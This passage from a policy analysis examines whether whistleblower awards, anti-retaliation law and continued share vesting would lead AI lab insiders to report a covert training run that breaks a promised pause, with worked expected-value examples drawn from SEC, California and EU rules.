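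The SEC's past awards also look small beside lab equity. Bullock and Arnold report that by mid-2025 the SEC had paid more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 whistleblowers, an average of about $5 million. For an award of that size, the insider would need a 44% chance of payment to break even. The insider might also wait years for the money, since the SEC pays only after it has won its case and collected the penalty.

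The calculation also assumes that investors cared about the pause. If the news would not move the share price, the insider's expected loss falls to $1.5 million, but it becomes harder to show that the false statement was material. The SEC might then impose no penalty, and the insider would receive no award.

An award could still make insiders less inclined to wait for a colleague to report. The SEC pays for original information, so an insider who reports after someone else may get nothing. Members of the covert team can also qualify, but the SEC may reduce their awards if they took part in the wrongdoing, and reporting does not give them immunity.

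Most of the laws that might cover a broken pause pay no awards at all:

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Largest penalty for the developer's conduct | Award to the person who reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | $1 million per violation | None |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | In force | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | None |
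| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill pending | None; a worker who suffers retaliation can seek compensation | None |
| US securities law | In force | No single ceiling | 10–30% of the money collected |

Adding awards to SB 53 would achieve little unless California also raised the penalties. An award of 30% of the maximum penalty would pay the insider $300,000 for one violation. With a 20% chance of payment, its expected value is $60,000, less than 3% of the expected loss. An $11 million award would require 37 separate violations, each with the maximum penalty.

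The EU's maximum fine is large enough to fund a sufficient award. It is 3% of revenue, which for OpenAI would be about $390 million, since its 2025 revenue was about $13 billion, judging from the share that went on stock pay. An award of 10% of the fine would be $39 million, more than three times what the insider needs. But the EU does not pay such awards, so for now the SEC offers the only realistic prospect of one.

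Legal 500 also mentions the False Claims Act, which lets people sue on the US government's behalf and share the money recovered. The Act could help if a developer, to get paid, had falsely told a government customer that it was keeping a pause. It would not cover a promise made only to the public.

### How staff and managers respond to rewards

Beri and Baker argue that awards for AI whistleblowers should exceed the 10–30% of penalties that the SEC pays, unless the penalties are high enough. They rely on an economic model by Givati (2016), in which the best reward rises with the wrongdoer's gain from breaking the law and with the whistleblower's personal cost. Both are probably high in AI, where a violation could give a company a lead over its rivals and whistleblowers may give up very lucrative careers. The award should still be smaller than the penalty, because otherwise a company and an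 employee could arrange a violation together and split the profit.

If the insider in the example received 50% of the penalty, a penalty of $22 million would be enough, compared with $37 million at 30%. Beri and Baker caution that introducing a very generous programme all at once might make AI companies resist other rules, such as audits. They suggest that governments might expand it gradually.

Large awards could also attract false reports. Beri and Baker reply that these do little harm if the office receiving them can identify them as false, but that takes staff. They cite critics who say the SEC has only 30–50 people to sort through tens of thousands of tips a year. An office with little AI expertise might struggle to tell a covert training run from a permitted experiment.

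*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) found in a laboratory experiment that financial rewards significantly increased whistleblowing. The rewards did not substantially weaken people's motivation from expected social approval or disapproval. Beri and Baker describe the wider evidence on whether money undermines moral motives as conflicting. The sums used in a laboratory are also tiny compared with the value of an AI researcher's shares.

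The effect may also depend on what kind of shares people hold. *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018) compared managers paid in restricted stock, which they could not freely sell, with managers whose stock had no restrictions. Restricted stock could make managers more willing to report when large rewards were available, but less willing when they were not. This qualifies the finding that Scheetz and colleagues took from the same experiment, that managers with restricted stock were more willing to report than those who could sell.

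If lab staff behave like those managers, OpenAI's employees are in a worse position than staff at a company who can sell their shares whenever they like. They depend on OpenAI to arrange share sales, and an award for reporting a broken pause would be uncertain. Rewards might therefore change more decisions at OpenAI. But the experiment did not test people with millions of dollars at stake, or people who thought the wrongdoing might be good for the world.

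Very large rewards could also lead managers to withhold information from workers. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a theoretical model by Ronghuo Zheng of the University of Texas at Austin and Lin Nan of Purdue University. In the model, a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell a worker, who could then fix it or report it to a regulator. The manager shares the information when rewards are moderate, but withholds it when they are too large, expecting the worker to report. The defect may then remain, and there may be fewer reports.

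Large awards would give a company planning a covert run more reason to limit who knows about it. Suppose an award doubles each insider's chance of reporting from 2% to 4%, and insiders decide independently. With 100 insiders, the chance of at least one report rises from 87% to 98%. But if the company cuts the team to 30 in response, the chance falls to 71%. In this example, the award makes exposure more likely only if at least 50 people still know about the run.

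A team that small might take longer to finish the run, or fail. The greater danger may be to honest projects. If managers feared that an engineer could collect $11 million for reporting any safety problem, they might tell fewer people about problems that the engineers could have fixed. Zheng and Nan did not use data from real companies, so their model does not show how large a reward must be before this happens.

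### Protecting the shares

Awards are meant to make up for equity after it is lost. A more direct approach is to stop companies from taking it away, which has partly happened for vested shares. In May 2024, OpenAI dropped its threat to cancel them, but Bullock and Arnold point out that its promise did not change the law that had allowed it to propose such terms, so another company could still try them.

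SB 53 now forbids contracts that would prevent covered employees from making protected reports, and Grassley's bill would stop companies from using contracts to waive the rights it creates. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because people who don't know an agreement is unenforceable may still stay silent. They want Congress to copy SEC Rule 21F-17, which makes it a violation to impose a silencing agreement, even if it silences nobody. One SEC case under that rule ended in an $18 million penalty.

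Sayidali and colleagues also propose adding a sentence to federal law that would expressly make taking back equity unlawful retaliation. The current bills might already cover this, but a court could decide that the value of a private company's shares is too speculative to compensate. The risk is greater at OpenAI, whose shares have no public price, than at Anthropic, where anyone can look up the share price on the day of a dismissal.

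Unvested shares need a different rule, because they lapse when an employee is dismissed, without the company taking anything back. A law or contract could let shares keep vesting after a good-faith report, even if the company dismisses the employee who made it. In the example, this would cut the insider's expected loss from $2.2 million to $1.0 million. An award with a 20% chance of payment would have to be $6 million to be worth as much. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill expressly provides for continued vesting, and none of the proposals described here includes it.

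A company would probably object that staff facing dismissal for poor work could make a report just to keep their shares. Requiring reports to be made in good faith would prevent some of this but create disputes. Vesting could continue while an outside body examined the report, and stop only if that body found it dishonest. A developer could put such a rule in its own contracts without waiting for Congress, which would make its promise to pause more credible.

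Laws against retaliation offer some protection for unvested equity, since an employee who wins a case may get the job back or receive compensation. But winning can take years. Wilson and colleagues report that one federal investigation into the treatment of a Boeing whistleblower took nearly four years, about as long as a typical vesting schedule. They want AI whistleblowers to be able to go to federal court if the US Department of Labor has not decided their case within 180 days.

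Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objections to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies. An insider who had seen this could reasonably doubt that a ban on retaliation would save their job. Automatic vesting would help because the insider would not have to prove why the company dismissed them.

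### Insiders who think the run is right

None of these measures would persuade an insider who believes the covert run is necessary to keep a reckless rival from taking the lead. Fear of losing the $2.2 million isn't what keeps that person silent, so removing the loss gives them no reason to speak. They might even see an award as a bribe to betray the mission. Money and legal protection help most with people who already think the run is wrong but fear what they would lose by reporting it.

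The law might influence some believers indirectly. Bullock and Arnold suggest that legal protection strongly signals that governments value whistleblowing, which could make reporting feel less disloyal. Someone willing to excuse a broken promise might also hesitate if continuing the lie meant breaking the law. But a person who thinks the future of humanity is at stake may be willing to break the law too.

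Evidence about rivals could change an insider's belief that they are still training. In the earlier example, the secret run was justified only if the chance of this was above 75%. Suppose an insider puts the chance at 80%, and an inspector then reports finding no forbidden training. If the inspector would miss a cheating rival 30% of the time and clear an honest one 90% of the time, the insider should lower the estimate to about 57%, and the run would no longer seem justified. If the inspector would instead miss cheating 80% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 78%, and the insider could still defend the run.

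Some current proposals could produce such evidence. Anthropic's draft federal bill would require registered outside evaluators to review each of the largest developers regularly, according to Baker Botts. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which would require companies training the most capable models to submit to independent verification. Either bill could reassure staff at a rival company only if the evaluators checked whether developers had kept their pauses and published what they found. Neither would open Chinese developers to inspection, so an insider whose main fear was China would learn little.

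The evidence would also have to reach a member of the covert team before the training run ended, which is much more likely in a six-month pause than in one of a few days.
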